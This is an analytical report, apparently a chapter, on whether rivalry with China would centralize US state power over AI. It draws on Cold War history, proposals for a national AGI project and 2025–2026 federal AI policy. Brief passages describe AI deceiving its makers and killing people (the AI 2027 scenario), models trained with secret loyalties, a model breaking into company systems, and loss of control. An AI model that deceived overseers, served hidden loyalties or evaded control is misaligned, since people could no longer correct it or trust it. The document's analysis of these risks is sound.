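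Other evidence points against nuclear weapons having a general effect on executive power. Roosevelt had greatly enlarged the presidency before anyone had tested a bomb. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills, even though he had sole control of a nuclear arsenal. In the 1970s Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto, helped force him from office and set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. A British prime minister can also order a nuclear attack, but the House of Commons can remove the government by a simple majority.

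Wills is clearly right about one decision and about the precedent for secrecy. The rest is harder to attribute to the bomb, because the Cold War also gave presidents a large standing army, overseas bases and new intelligence agencies, any of which could have had the same effect.

### Lasswell's fear and Friedberg's answer

Harold Lasswell published "The Garrison State" in January 1941, before the United States entered World War II. Bombers had exposed whole populations to attack, so he expected governments to organize everyone for defense. Soldiers would learn to run factories and manage public opinion. The state would make everyone work, by force if necessary, and would narrow differences in income to keep up morale. Elections might continue for show. Lasswell considered this probable but not inevitable, and hoped that describing it would help supporters of democracy prevent it.

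The United States entered the Cold War with many of the conditions Harold Lasswell had described in his account of the garrison state. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argued that it did not become one because the Constitution gave opponents many places to block a proposal and because Americans were widely suspicious of central government. That suspicion also gave taxpayers, businesses and members of Congress respectable reasons to protect their own interests.

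| What officials wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Military training for all young men | Truman asked for it repeatedly, but Congress never put it into effect; a selective draft continued until 1973 |
| Higher taxes for a long military buildup | Congress raised taxes for the Korean War and cut them afterwards |
| Central planning of industry, including moving factories away from likely targets | Business and Congress resisted compulsion, and most factories stayed where they were |
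| Weapons from government arsenals | Private contractors took over most of the work |

These limits also shaped military strategy. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than the army he would otherwise have needed. Federal revenue stayed between roughly 16 and 19 percent of GDP from 1952 to 1989. Military spending fell below 5 percent of GDP in the late 1970s and rose only to about 6 percent in the 1980s, when American intelligence estimated the Soviet share at 15 to 17 percent.

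Friedberg argued that restraint helped the United States win the Cold War. A lighter burden left more capital and talent for the civilian economy, and the public was willing to bear it for forty years. Private firms and universities competed for research contracts, so one bad official decision was less likely to block a promising technology. The Soviet government could order its best engineers into weapons work, but the rest of its economy stagnated.

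The American record in the Cold War shows that a country can stay ahead of a centralized rival for decades without copying the rival's system. This is one of the best arguments against the claim that a race requires centralization, although a single contest is not proof. The United States began the Cold War with a much larger economy and acquired richer allies. Soviet central planning dated from the late 1920s, so rivalry with Washington did not create it.

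Friedberg's case is also stronger on taxes and labor than on science and secrecy. The federal government paid for about two thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s, much of it for defense and space. This amounted to an industrial policy, though few called it one. The FBI spied on lawful political groups, and the CIA opened Americans' mail. Congress did not investigate these programs thoroughly until 1975. The interests that resisted taxes and the draft knew what they were being asked to give up, but they could not lobby against surveillance they did not know about.

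### Civil rights and foreign opinion

Competition with the Soviet Union also gave the American government a reason to expand rights. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak describes how Soviet propaganda publicized lynchings and segregation, while American diplomats reported that such stories were weakening support for the United States in Asia and Africa. The Justice Department's December 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the challenge to segregated schools, quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson on how discrimination harmed foreign relations.

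The Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in May 1954, and the government's Voice of America began broadcasting the news abroad within an hour. Three years later, Eisenhower sent troops to protect Black students in Little Rock, Arkansas, and told the nation that its enemies were "gloating over this incident". Power moved to the national government and its courts from state officials who had denied Black citizens their rights, so centralization does not always weaken protection for individuals.

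Foreign pressure was only one cause. Black lawyers had begun their campaign against segregated education in the 1930s, and Black voters in northern cities mattered more to politicians each decade. The Court's opinion in *Brown* did not mention foreign relations. The Cold War also hurt some critics of segregation. The State Department took away the passports of the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who had both condemned American racism to foreign audiences. Dudziak thinks concern for the national image favored formal reforms that looked good abroad and did less to improve Black Americans' economic position.

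Earlier rulers had made concessions because they needed money or soldiers, while Washington made them because it needed foreign approval. A government that no longer depended on its own people's labor might still need that approval. But this pressure works only when rivals compete for admiration and the abuse is visible from abroad.

### Studies of rivalry without war

Latin America offers more evidence on whether rivalry has these effects without a major war. Thies (2005), in *War, Rivalry, and State Building in Latin America*, suggested that scholars had dismissed the bellicist thesis there because they looked only at wars. He used statistical models that compare countries over time to study lasting rivalries between states and armed rivals within them. Both affected the state's ability to raise revenue in the way the thesis predicts, which suggests that a threatened government can collect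 more tax without going to war.

Later researchers have questioned whether this holds everywhere. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*, which covers the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, hypothesizes that alliances, international norms about territory and a country's type of government can change the size and direction of rivalry's effect on taxes. *Rebels, Rivals, and Post-colonial State-building* examined 72 developing countries from 1972 to 2002 and found that governments that fought rebels operating across borders became better at raising revenue, while those that took action against rival states collected less tax. Perhaps a government can put off hard reforms when a rival is only a potential danger, but not when rebels are already attacking.

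Taxes measure a state's strength but don't show who controls it. Gibler (2010) addressed control in *Outside-In*, arguing that when a foreign state threatens a country's territory, opposition politicians have strong incentives to support the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto players, the bodies whose consent he needs to change policy. A rally that might have lasted months can thus produce a lasting change in institutions. *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, by Karreth, Tir and Gibler, extends the argument to the collapse of democracies and adds that a threatened border leads governments to keep large land armies, which also strengthen the leader at home.

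Gibler found that territorial disputes affect centralization differently from other conflicts. China claims no American territory, so his theory gives less reason to expect centralization in the United States than in Taiwan. The theory resembles Otto Hintze's contrast between England and Prussia, which had exposed borders.

The first step in Gibler's theory, in which the opposition supports the leader, looks doubtful in the United States today. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Myrick used three kinds of evidence to test whether foreign threats bring Democrats and Republicans together.

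| Evidence | What she measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches in Congress about 30 countries that triggered 71 crises between 1873 and 2015 | How accurately software could guess a speaker's party from the words | Accuracy, usually about 73 percent, fell by 1.2 points in a crisis; the drop was smaller or vanished after she adjusted for changes over time |
| 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 | The gap between the parties' average ratings of the president, from −1 (disapprove) to 1 (approve) | The gap narrowed by about 0.08 during a crisis, and half of that was gone by the next survey; election years widened it by about 0.12 |
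| An experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019 | Opinions after reading about threats from China | The effect depended on who delivered the warning |

In the experiment, a fifth of the participants read no report. The others read real findings from American intelligence, which Myrick attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Compared with reading no report, reading the expert version cut the gap between the parties' views of the Chinese threat by about two-thirds, while reading the administration version doubled it. The administration version also roughly doubled the gap over whether military force against China was acceptable. Neither version made partisans dislike each other less.

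Opinion on China has changed since then. Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with about 3,300 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version that attributed the warning to the Biden administration. Members of both parties became more willing to back tough policies on China, whoever gave the warning, but hostility between the parties again did not fall. The survey experiments in *Us And Them* (2025) also found that a vivid foreign threat does not by itself reduce polarization.

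A threat that fails to unite the parties may still strengthen the president, because he does not need the opposition's support if Congress is too divided to stop him. Polarization makes Congress less able to check presidential power, according to IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*. Leaders in the United States may therefore gain power during a rivalry without the national unity that Gibler's theory requires. Myrick's surveys measured attitudes rather than changes in law, so they cannot test this possibility.

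### Where the comparison with AI fails

The political conditions of the Manhattan Project would be hard to repeat for the AI version that some people call for. In 1942 there was no atomic industry, so the government could own the plants from the start. Private companies built frontier AI with investors' money and already sell it to the public. Congress would have to buy or seize working businesses and compensate their owners to create a government monopoly like the one it created in 1946, and many of the engineers could quit. The companies would therefore start with far more bargaining power than the contractors who ran Oak Ridge or Hanford had.

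Civilian uses are a second obstacle to a government monopoly on AI. When Congress banned private ownership of fissionable material, nobody's job or household depended on it, and commercial nuclear power was years away. Congress began to loosen the monopoly as soon as commercial reactors seemed within reach. A comparable ban on AI would burden businesses and voters every day. The atomic record suggests that a government would find it easier to keep a monopoly on specialized military systems than on frontier models in general.

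Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Fuchs could give Moscow a design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and each bomb used up several kilograms of it. Someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product. Chips are more like fissionable material, but running a stolen model takes much less compute than training it, and companies use the same kinds of chips for ordinary business.

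It is less clear that nuclear rivals, unlike AI rivals, can stop once they have enough weapons. The American stockpile passed 31,000 warheads in the 1960s, and the Soviet stockpile reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. Treaties and the end of the Cold War brought the numbers down, long after each side had enough to deter the other.

Nuclear command offers little guidance on who should control AI. Firing a nuclear weapon is a rare and unmistakable act, so a rule can reserve it for one person. Thousands of officials could use AI at the same time for intelligence, policing, benefits and military planning, and no president could approve each use. Nuclear weapons were also almost useless for governing Americans, whereas AI could help a president audit taxpayers, follow journalists or replace uncooperative civil servants.

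## Proposals for a single national AGI project

Some Americans want their government to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) much as it developed the atomic bomb. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody has tried such a project, so the evidence for and against it comes from forecasts, models and analogies.

### Two calls for a project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single national AGI project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the U.S. government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to hesitate until a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that hacked critical systems, and then to act as suddenly as they did in March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than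 10 percent of GDP within a few weeks.

He called this a forecast rather than a recommendation, but he also gave reasons for wanting it. He thought that private companies could not keep out Chinese spies, and that competition would push some of them to neglect safety. He argued that a government project might build a big enough lead to pause if a model began to look dangerous. He also objected to letting a chief executive command what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

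The idea gained official support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opened by asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on trade and security. The members approved the report unanimously, according to the chairman's speech at the report's release, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

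The commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. It did not ask for the companies to merge, and Congress could have carried out the proposal by paying several of them to compete. The recommendation includes no plan for supervising the program, although elsewhere on the same list the commission recommended making the executive branch more accountable to Congress for economic policy toward China.

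Congress had not created the program two years later. The commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens by recommending a different kind of centralization, a single agency that would combine the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions.

### How one project would work

The project would first need chips. Aschenbrenner expected the cloud companies and laboratories to enter a joint venture more or less voluntarily, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the military. The government might also compel them under the Defense Production Act. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that if the government used the act to take most of the compute, it might prevent anyone else from training a frontier model, even if it owned no AI companies itself. She adds that experts dispute whether the government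 could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

Government money would matter less than it did in 1942. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. Stargate, a private data center venture, had already committed to roughly that much. But the government could pool chips that competitors now use separately.

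A simple calculation shows how much time pooling might save. If a project has k times as much compute as the largest laboratory had alone, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, the project gains

t = ln k / ln g

years. Suppose that three equal laboratories merge, so k is 3, and that g is 4. The project then gains about 0.8 years, or nine and a half months. That could be valuable if, as Aschenbrenner believes, a lead of months might decide a war. But it is a one-time gain, because once the laboratories have merged there is nobody left to merge with. The real gain would also be smaller if some of the chips had to keep serving customers.

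Researchers from the merged laboratories could share methods that their employers now hide from one another. Aschenbrenner imagined moving a few hundred of them to a secure site, where the government would vet them, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. The president would give orders through a single chain of command, replacing several chief executives and boards. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to know about the project this time, and suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian products based on the work, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

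Aschenbrenner left most governance details open. Hastings-Woodhouse tried to fill them in without taking a position on whether the project should exist. Under her proposal, technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a predefined list. For emergencies, she cited CRITIC, a Cold War system that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could trigger a pause, and a board created by Congress could block the training of a new model.

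These measures are better suited to preventing accidents than abuses of power. The board would consist of technical experts, who are qualified to judge AI risk but have no special claim to decide whether a president may use the system for domestic surveillance. Hastings-Woodhouse wants contingency plans for an internal power grab, but assigns them to a division whose main job is to track foreign adversaries. The history of atomic energy also suggests that a well-informed oversight body may press for faster development.

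### A decisive lead, stolen weights and a close rival

The case for the project depends on three claims: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that China would steal the weights from private companies, and that China is close enough to win. By late 2026, the evidence for each claim had changed somewhat since Aschenbrenner wrote.

According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a decisive advantage would require progress too fast for other states to catch up or intervene. The winner would also need to be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. AI systems can now break into a company's computers on their own, as one of OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, but finding every missile submarine would take far greater capabilities. Chinese models have also stayed close enough to American ones to compete for American customers, so leads in AI look temporary so far.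 However, Aschenbrenner's claim is about much more capable systems. If those could speed up AI research, the leader might pull ahead in a way that isn't possible with today's models.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's warning that American companies would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. In a joint report that November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which seems to confirm his prediction.

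However, extraction usually means distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to another developer's model and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only customer access, through one account or several thousand. Moving researchers to a secure site would not stop distillation while the project sold access to its models, and if it stopped selling access, American businesses would lose tools they use. Distillation is therefore a reason to monitor customers more closely, which separate companies can do. Theft of model weights remains a real danger, but it is harder to measure because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

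Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their weights without government help. But a government project could have security problems of its own. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese intelligence could reach the project through compromised components in its data centers, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. If that is right, the government would be gathering its most valuable models in data centers that China could already have penetrated.

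China is close behind in model performance and further behind in chips. The commission's 2024 report described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies in general, with the leader varying by technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The House committee described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, as near the frontier. On chips, the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) still found a significant gap in available computing power, due mainly to American export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Chinese companies had narrowed the gap by renting Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, and the Commerce Department had just issued a rule to stop the practice.

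China's AI models are close to those of the United States, but it is short of chips. This gives the United States reason to enforce its export controls, but only a weak reason to merge its laboratories. The US government might one day cite Chinese competition to justify a merger, yet in December 2025 it agreed to sell China better chips.

Even if all three claims were true, the conclusion would also require that a single government project be faster and more secure than several companies. Aschenbrenner treats this as fairly obvious, though he acknowledges the government's failings. He notes that officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his early work on the chain reaction, and that the slow start may have delayed the atomic bomb by a year.

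### One project or several

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2026 that the United States would lose the race if it nationalized its AI companies. Aaron Friedberg's account of the Cold War gives this some support, because he credited competition among private contractors and universities with keeping American technology ahead. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, though it had a definite product to build and no customers to serve.

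The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought. It considers what would change if one project replaced several, and finds that in most areas where a single project is supposed to help, it could also make things worse.

| Issue | How one project could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western companies | They would no longer compete to release models first | Regulation could slow them anyway, and competition also gives them a reason to expose one another's failures |
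| Racing with China | Pooled compute could lengthen the lead and leave time to pause | China might merge its own laboratories, and a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to pause |
| Security | There would be fewer systems to defend, with more government help | The project would attract more serious attacks, and the government could also help separate companies |
| Power | Law could limit the project's profits and lobbying, and let many companies sell products based on its models | Nobody outside would have comparable AI, and leaders could later drop the limits |

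How much the United States would gain from a merger depends heavily on China's response. By the calculation above, if China also merged three equal laboratories, it too would gain about nine and a half months, leaving the American lead unchanged. Both countries would have given up domestic competition without gaining on the other. Rulers in early modern Europe who raised taxes to match each other's armies were in a similar position, although they kept the tax offices afterward.

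Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up, which lets other people use them, whereas a single project could keep its best model to itself. It would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, because the president's time is limited.

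Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve everyone. Outside experts might notice, but a merged project would employ most of the people able to find such a flaw, and they would report to the leader they might need to expose. Formal checks would help, though Forethought doubts they would hold once the project had become powerful. Unlike companies, which must respond to the market to stay in business, the project would follow its charter only as long as someone could enforce it.

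Aschenbrenner has a similar fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for far longer than any AI company's board has restrained anyone. This comparison is fair for the present. But if AI did the officers' work, the check would depend on whether its designers had built it to refuse illegal orders, and a single project would leave that choice to a small group. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest if the alternative is one company winning outright, and weaker if the alternative is several companies that monitor each other under government oversight.

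### Why the race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume that the case for racing is correct and examine what else would follow. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. Chinese leaders could try to steal the results, and if they succeeded, the United States would gain no lead. If security prevented theft, China would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished, and a limited strike might seem less dangerous to its leaders than defeat.

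Katzke and Futerman argue that the project could avoid provoking China only if China failed to notice it, failed to understand it, or expected to win. A project on this scale would be hard to hide. If China did not understand superintelligence, there would be no race, and if it expected to win, the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety. They add that a decisive lead implies very rapid progress, and that people would find it hardest to keep control of the system during such progress.

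The last danger is the threat to American democracy, such as a coup by the few people in charge of the system. A race would make this worse, because those people would have built the system quickly and in secret, without public debate about who should control it.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed grid matches this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. A country should then hold back if

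10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one in nine. At those values, even rather poor inspections would provide enough trust.

The result depends heavily on how bad losing is. Elsewhere Katzke and Futerman write that states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, yet in this illustration it is only one point worse than a mutual race. If losing scored −20, a country would need to be more than 72 percent sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself, and inspections would have to be much better. Katzke and Futerman can answer that racing is nearly as bad as losing, given the risks of war and loss of control. Much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how much worse losing is than racing, which neither side can measure.

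They are optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers and would look different from civilian AI. The first point is sound for now, although they concede that more efficient training, or training spread across many sites, would weaken it. The second looks doubtful, because American companies are pursuing superintelligence by improving the same general models they sell to businesses.

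Treating each country as a single player is also a problem. The danger to democracy counts as a harm to the United States, but the officials who would control the system would gain power. A president deciding whether to race might therefore see only two of the three serious dangers that the public should see. The domestic argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is thus more persuasive as a warning to citizens and legislators than as a reason for leaders to hold back.

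### Control without ownership

The government could also take a course between merging AI companies into a single national project and leaving the industry alone. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Katzke predicted "soft nationalization", in which the government steadily gains control over AI companies without owning them. They expect national security worries to keep growing, and officials to respond with whatever combination of measures is enough at the time.

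The paper lists thirteen groups of measures, each running from light to heavy. Oversight might start with reports to an agency and extend to officials stationed permanently inside a laboratory, as the nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. Management might range from government advisers to a joint committee modeled on the War Industries Board of 1917, or to the government choosing the executives. Compute rules could range from a register of chips to state allocation of them. In one hypothetical scenario, American intelligence agencies learn in 2029 that China has built swarms of autonomous attack drones. The US government responds by requiring security clearances for key researchers, putting its representatives on company boards and issuing permits for advanced chips.

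Cheng and Katzke expect full nationalization only as a last resort. Private investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, and the laboratories would be hard to separate from companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have built AI into the rest of their business. Officials also tend to believe that competition keeps America ahead. Since lighter measures could meet most security needs, few presidents would want to fight for nationalization.

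This forecast has so far been more accurate than Aschenbrenner's, though his deadline has not passed. The voluntary early-access framework of June 2026 is a mild example of what Cheng and Katzke described. But their prediction is so broad that a single contract, a reporting rule and a complete buyout could all seem to confirm it. It would be wrong if Washington loosened its control while its fear of China grew. Trump took a step in that direction when he refused to sign the first draft of the June order, saying it might make the country lose its lead. Cheng and Katzke had partly allowed for this, since they expected the government to avoid slowing American research.

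Soft nationalization seems safer for checks and balances than a national project because it leaves separate companies that can refuse or sue, but Congress might have less influence over it. A merged project of the size Aschenbrenner describes would almost certainly need large appropriations, which would give Congress a chance to set conditions. An administration can pursue soft nationalization in small steps under existing laws, using contracts, security rules and private pressure, and Congress may not consider any single step important enough for a vote.

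### AI 2027, a scenario in which both countries centralize

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four coauthors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how this might happen. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Rivalry leads both governments to centralize AI development. Beijing orders its companies to merge, while Washington gradually takes control of its leading company, roughly as Cheng and Katzke predicted.

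| What happens in the scenario | What the authors have to assume |
|---|---|
| From mid-2026 China merges its best researchers into a group led by DeepCent and sends most new chips to one site | A shortage of chips leads Beijing to pool them instead of backing several companies |
| In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team | The theft succeeds and Washington discovers it |
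| During 2027 AI takes over most AI research, so progress speeds up and small leads become important | Automated research is not held up by shortages of compute or by slow experiments |
| In October a leak reveals that the newest model may be deceiving its makers, and officials join executives on a committee that oversees the company | OpenBrain is so far ahead that whoever controls it controls the technology |
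| In one ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move rivals' compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent | Neither Congress nor the courts stop him |

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the oversight committee keeps racing, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and humans stay in control, but that control rests with the committee's few members, and the better outcome depends on their choosing not to use the AI to seize power when they could.

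Most of the scenario's political steps are plausible assumptions. More effort went into modeling compute and the speed of AI research than into how Congress, judges or rival companies would react. The scenario assumes that the outside threat is real and that leaders respond to it by centralizing, so it can show how the mechanism might work but isn't evidence that it does. Courts sometimes stop a president who stretches an emergency power, as they did in *Youngstown* and the tariff ruling of 2026, and the companies that lost their compute would have strong reason to sue.

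In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, events that the scenario places in October 2027 would happen around early 2029. When they published the scenario, they already thought events would probably take somewhat longer than it described.

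Those grades mostly concern technology and business, since the scenario's main political changes begin in mid-2026. The first of these changes can already be compared with events. The House committee's November report says Beijing supports companies that give their models away, to make other countries depend on them. China could do that with its ordinary models while hiding a better one, but publishing near-frontier weights is an odd choice for a government trying to gather everything in one secure place.

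## Federal control of AI in the United States, 2025–2026

The United States has not created a national AGI project or merged its AI companies. Under President Trump, the federal government has changed its control over AI through executive orders, agreements with companies and task forces, without new laws from Congress. At first, Trump cited the race with China mainly as a reason to regulate less. During 2026, as AI models got better at breaking into computer systems, he began asking developers for early access to their models, but he limited these requests because of the race with China.

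### The 2023 reporting rule

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the weights and report the results of its safety tests. Companies also had to report any cluster of chips capable of 10²⁰ calculations per second. Such a cluster would reach the training threshold in about eleven and a half days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

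The rule gave the state information held by firms. It also favored the executive over Congress, since Biden relied on an existing power to collect information from businesses under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Fear of misuse explains the rule better than rivalry does. Biden's order defined the models of concern by their potential to help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or to escape human control. But he could use the act only by linking the rule to national defense.

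Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, he told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The reporting requirement had lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department never finished the detailed regulation. The federal government lost a power over AI firms while the rivalry with China continued, which counts against the idea that such powers only accumulate. Trump could remove this power easily because Biden had created it without Congress.

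### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

In July 2025 Trump released an AI Action Plan with nearly a hundred federal actions (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Much of the plan would loosen control of AI. It called on agencies to find and remove regulations that slow AI down and encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which spread the technology beyond a few developers.

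Two of the plan's recommendations would centralize power. The first was for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to their computing in a national emergency. This would secure by contract roughly what Title I of the Defense Production Act lets a president demand. The second was for agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding. The plan had no legal force of its own, so the recommendations mattered only if officials acted on them, as Trump did with the second.

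The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, centralizes research within the federal government. In the order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, Trump justified the mission by citing a "race for global technology dominance". He also compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one platform. The department had 120 days to catalog suitable datasets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*.

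Genesis reorganizes laboratories that the government already owned and takes nothing from private firms, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading. About two dozen organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, had agreed to take part by the end of 2025, so some of the benefit will go to large companies. Rivalry may not have been essential to the program, since the department had proposed a similar one, called FASST, in 2024, under a president who talked much less about dominance.

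### Washington against the states

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can make federal law. Trump's December 2025 order therefore worked indirectly. Besides the lawsuits and the threat to broadband money, he asked two federal commissions to consider national standards that might override state ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would leave states free to protect children and set rules for their own use of AI.

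Congress had already refused to block state AI laws. In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing them for up to ten years, and many supporters warned that fifty sets of rules would help China. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, so the China argument was evidently not enough to make senators override their own states. A second attempt, in that year's defense bill, also failed.

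Most of the best-known state laws survived.

| State | What the law does | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Took effect January 1, 2026 |
| Texas | Bans AI built to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | Took effect January 1, 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Places duties on large developers similar to California's | The governor signed it in December 2025; most of it takes effect January 1, 2027 |
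| Colorado | Required care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | The legislature replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 |

California's AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as Biden's rule. After Trump ended federal reporting, California began collecting some of the same information, and the administration then tried to stop states from regulating AI. This attempt to shift power from the states to the federal government has mostly failed so far, except perhaps in Colorado.

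In the opening lines of its order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register, the administration promises American "dominance across many domains", and in the preamble it argues that state rules threaten that goal. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later described the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Companies would have made that complaint even without a Chinese competitor. Rivalry gave the administration a public reason for the order, but the industry's dislike of compliance costs probably did as much to bring it about, and fear of hackers had little to do with it.

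### The order Trump refused to sign in May 2026

On May 21, 2026, Trump refused to sign an order on the review of new models because he feared losing the American lead. This is the best evidence that rivalry can block state control. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set the government's early access to advanced models at 90 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 set it at 30 days.

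Leading companies release major models every few months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of the time in which a new model is ahead of its competitors. Only the largest developers are likely to build models advanced enough for such a review, so they gained the most from the shorter period. Defense One's headline, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), describes the result accurately. The episode supports the AI Now Institute's argument that large technology firms use the race with China to resist regulation.

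However, the last-minute change may have been small. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, the day after the canceled signing, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to it. If that was the draft Trump refused, his objection delayed the order by twelve days and changed little of the wording, though cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would have required changing only one number. If officials had already cut the period before May 21, industry won its main victory during the drafting.

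Either way, Trump signed an order that gave the government a larger role in reviewing models than at any time since he revoked Biden's rule. The China argument limited the new control but did not prevent it.

The same argument does not always help large firms. Officials and members of Congress who fear China have also supported limits on chip exports, which have reduced Nvidia's sales. The AI Now Institute's claim fits the disputes over model reviews and state laws much better than it fits trade.

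### How early access works

The Congressional Research Service points out that some of the tasks in the June order resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. The two orders still differ in important ways in their approach to frontier models.

| | Biden's rule of 2023 | Trump's framework of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Which models does it cover? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those with advanced cyber capabilities, as measured by classified tests |
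| What does the government get? | Reports on security and safety tests | Access to the model itself |
| Who decides what is covered? | The Commerce Department, using a published number | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

A company, or an outside critic with a good estimate of the compute, could work out whether Biden's rule applied. Under the 2026 framework, a company has to ask the government, which gives more influence to an intelligence agency whose tests the public cannot inspect. However, a test of what a model can do is a better guide to danger than the amount of compute behind it, since a smaller model may also be good at hacking.

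Developers who join the framework also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model before everyone else. Early access is meant to let organizations such as banks and utilities repair their systems before criminals can use the model against them. It could also be commercially valuable, so officials would gain some influence over which companies benefit first.

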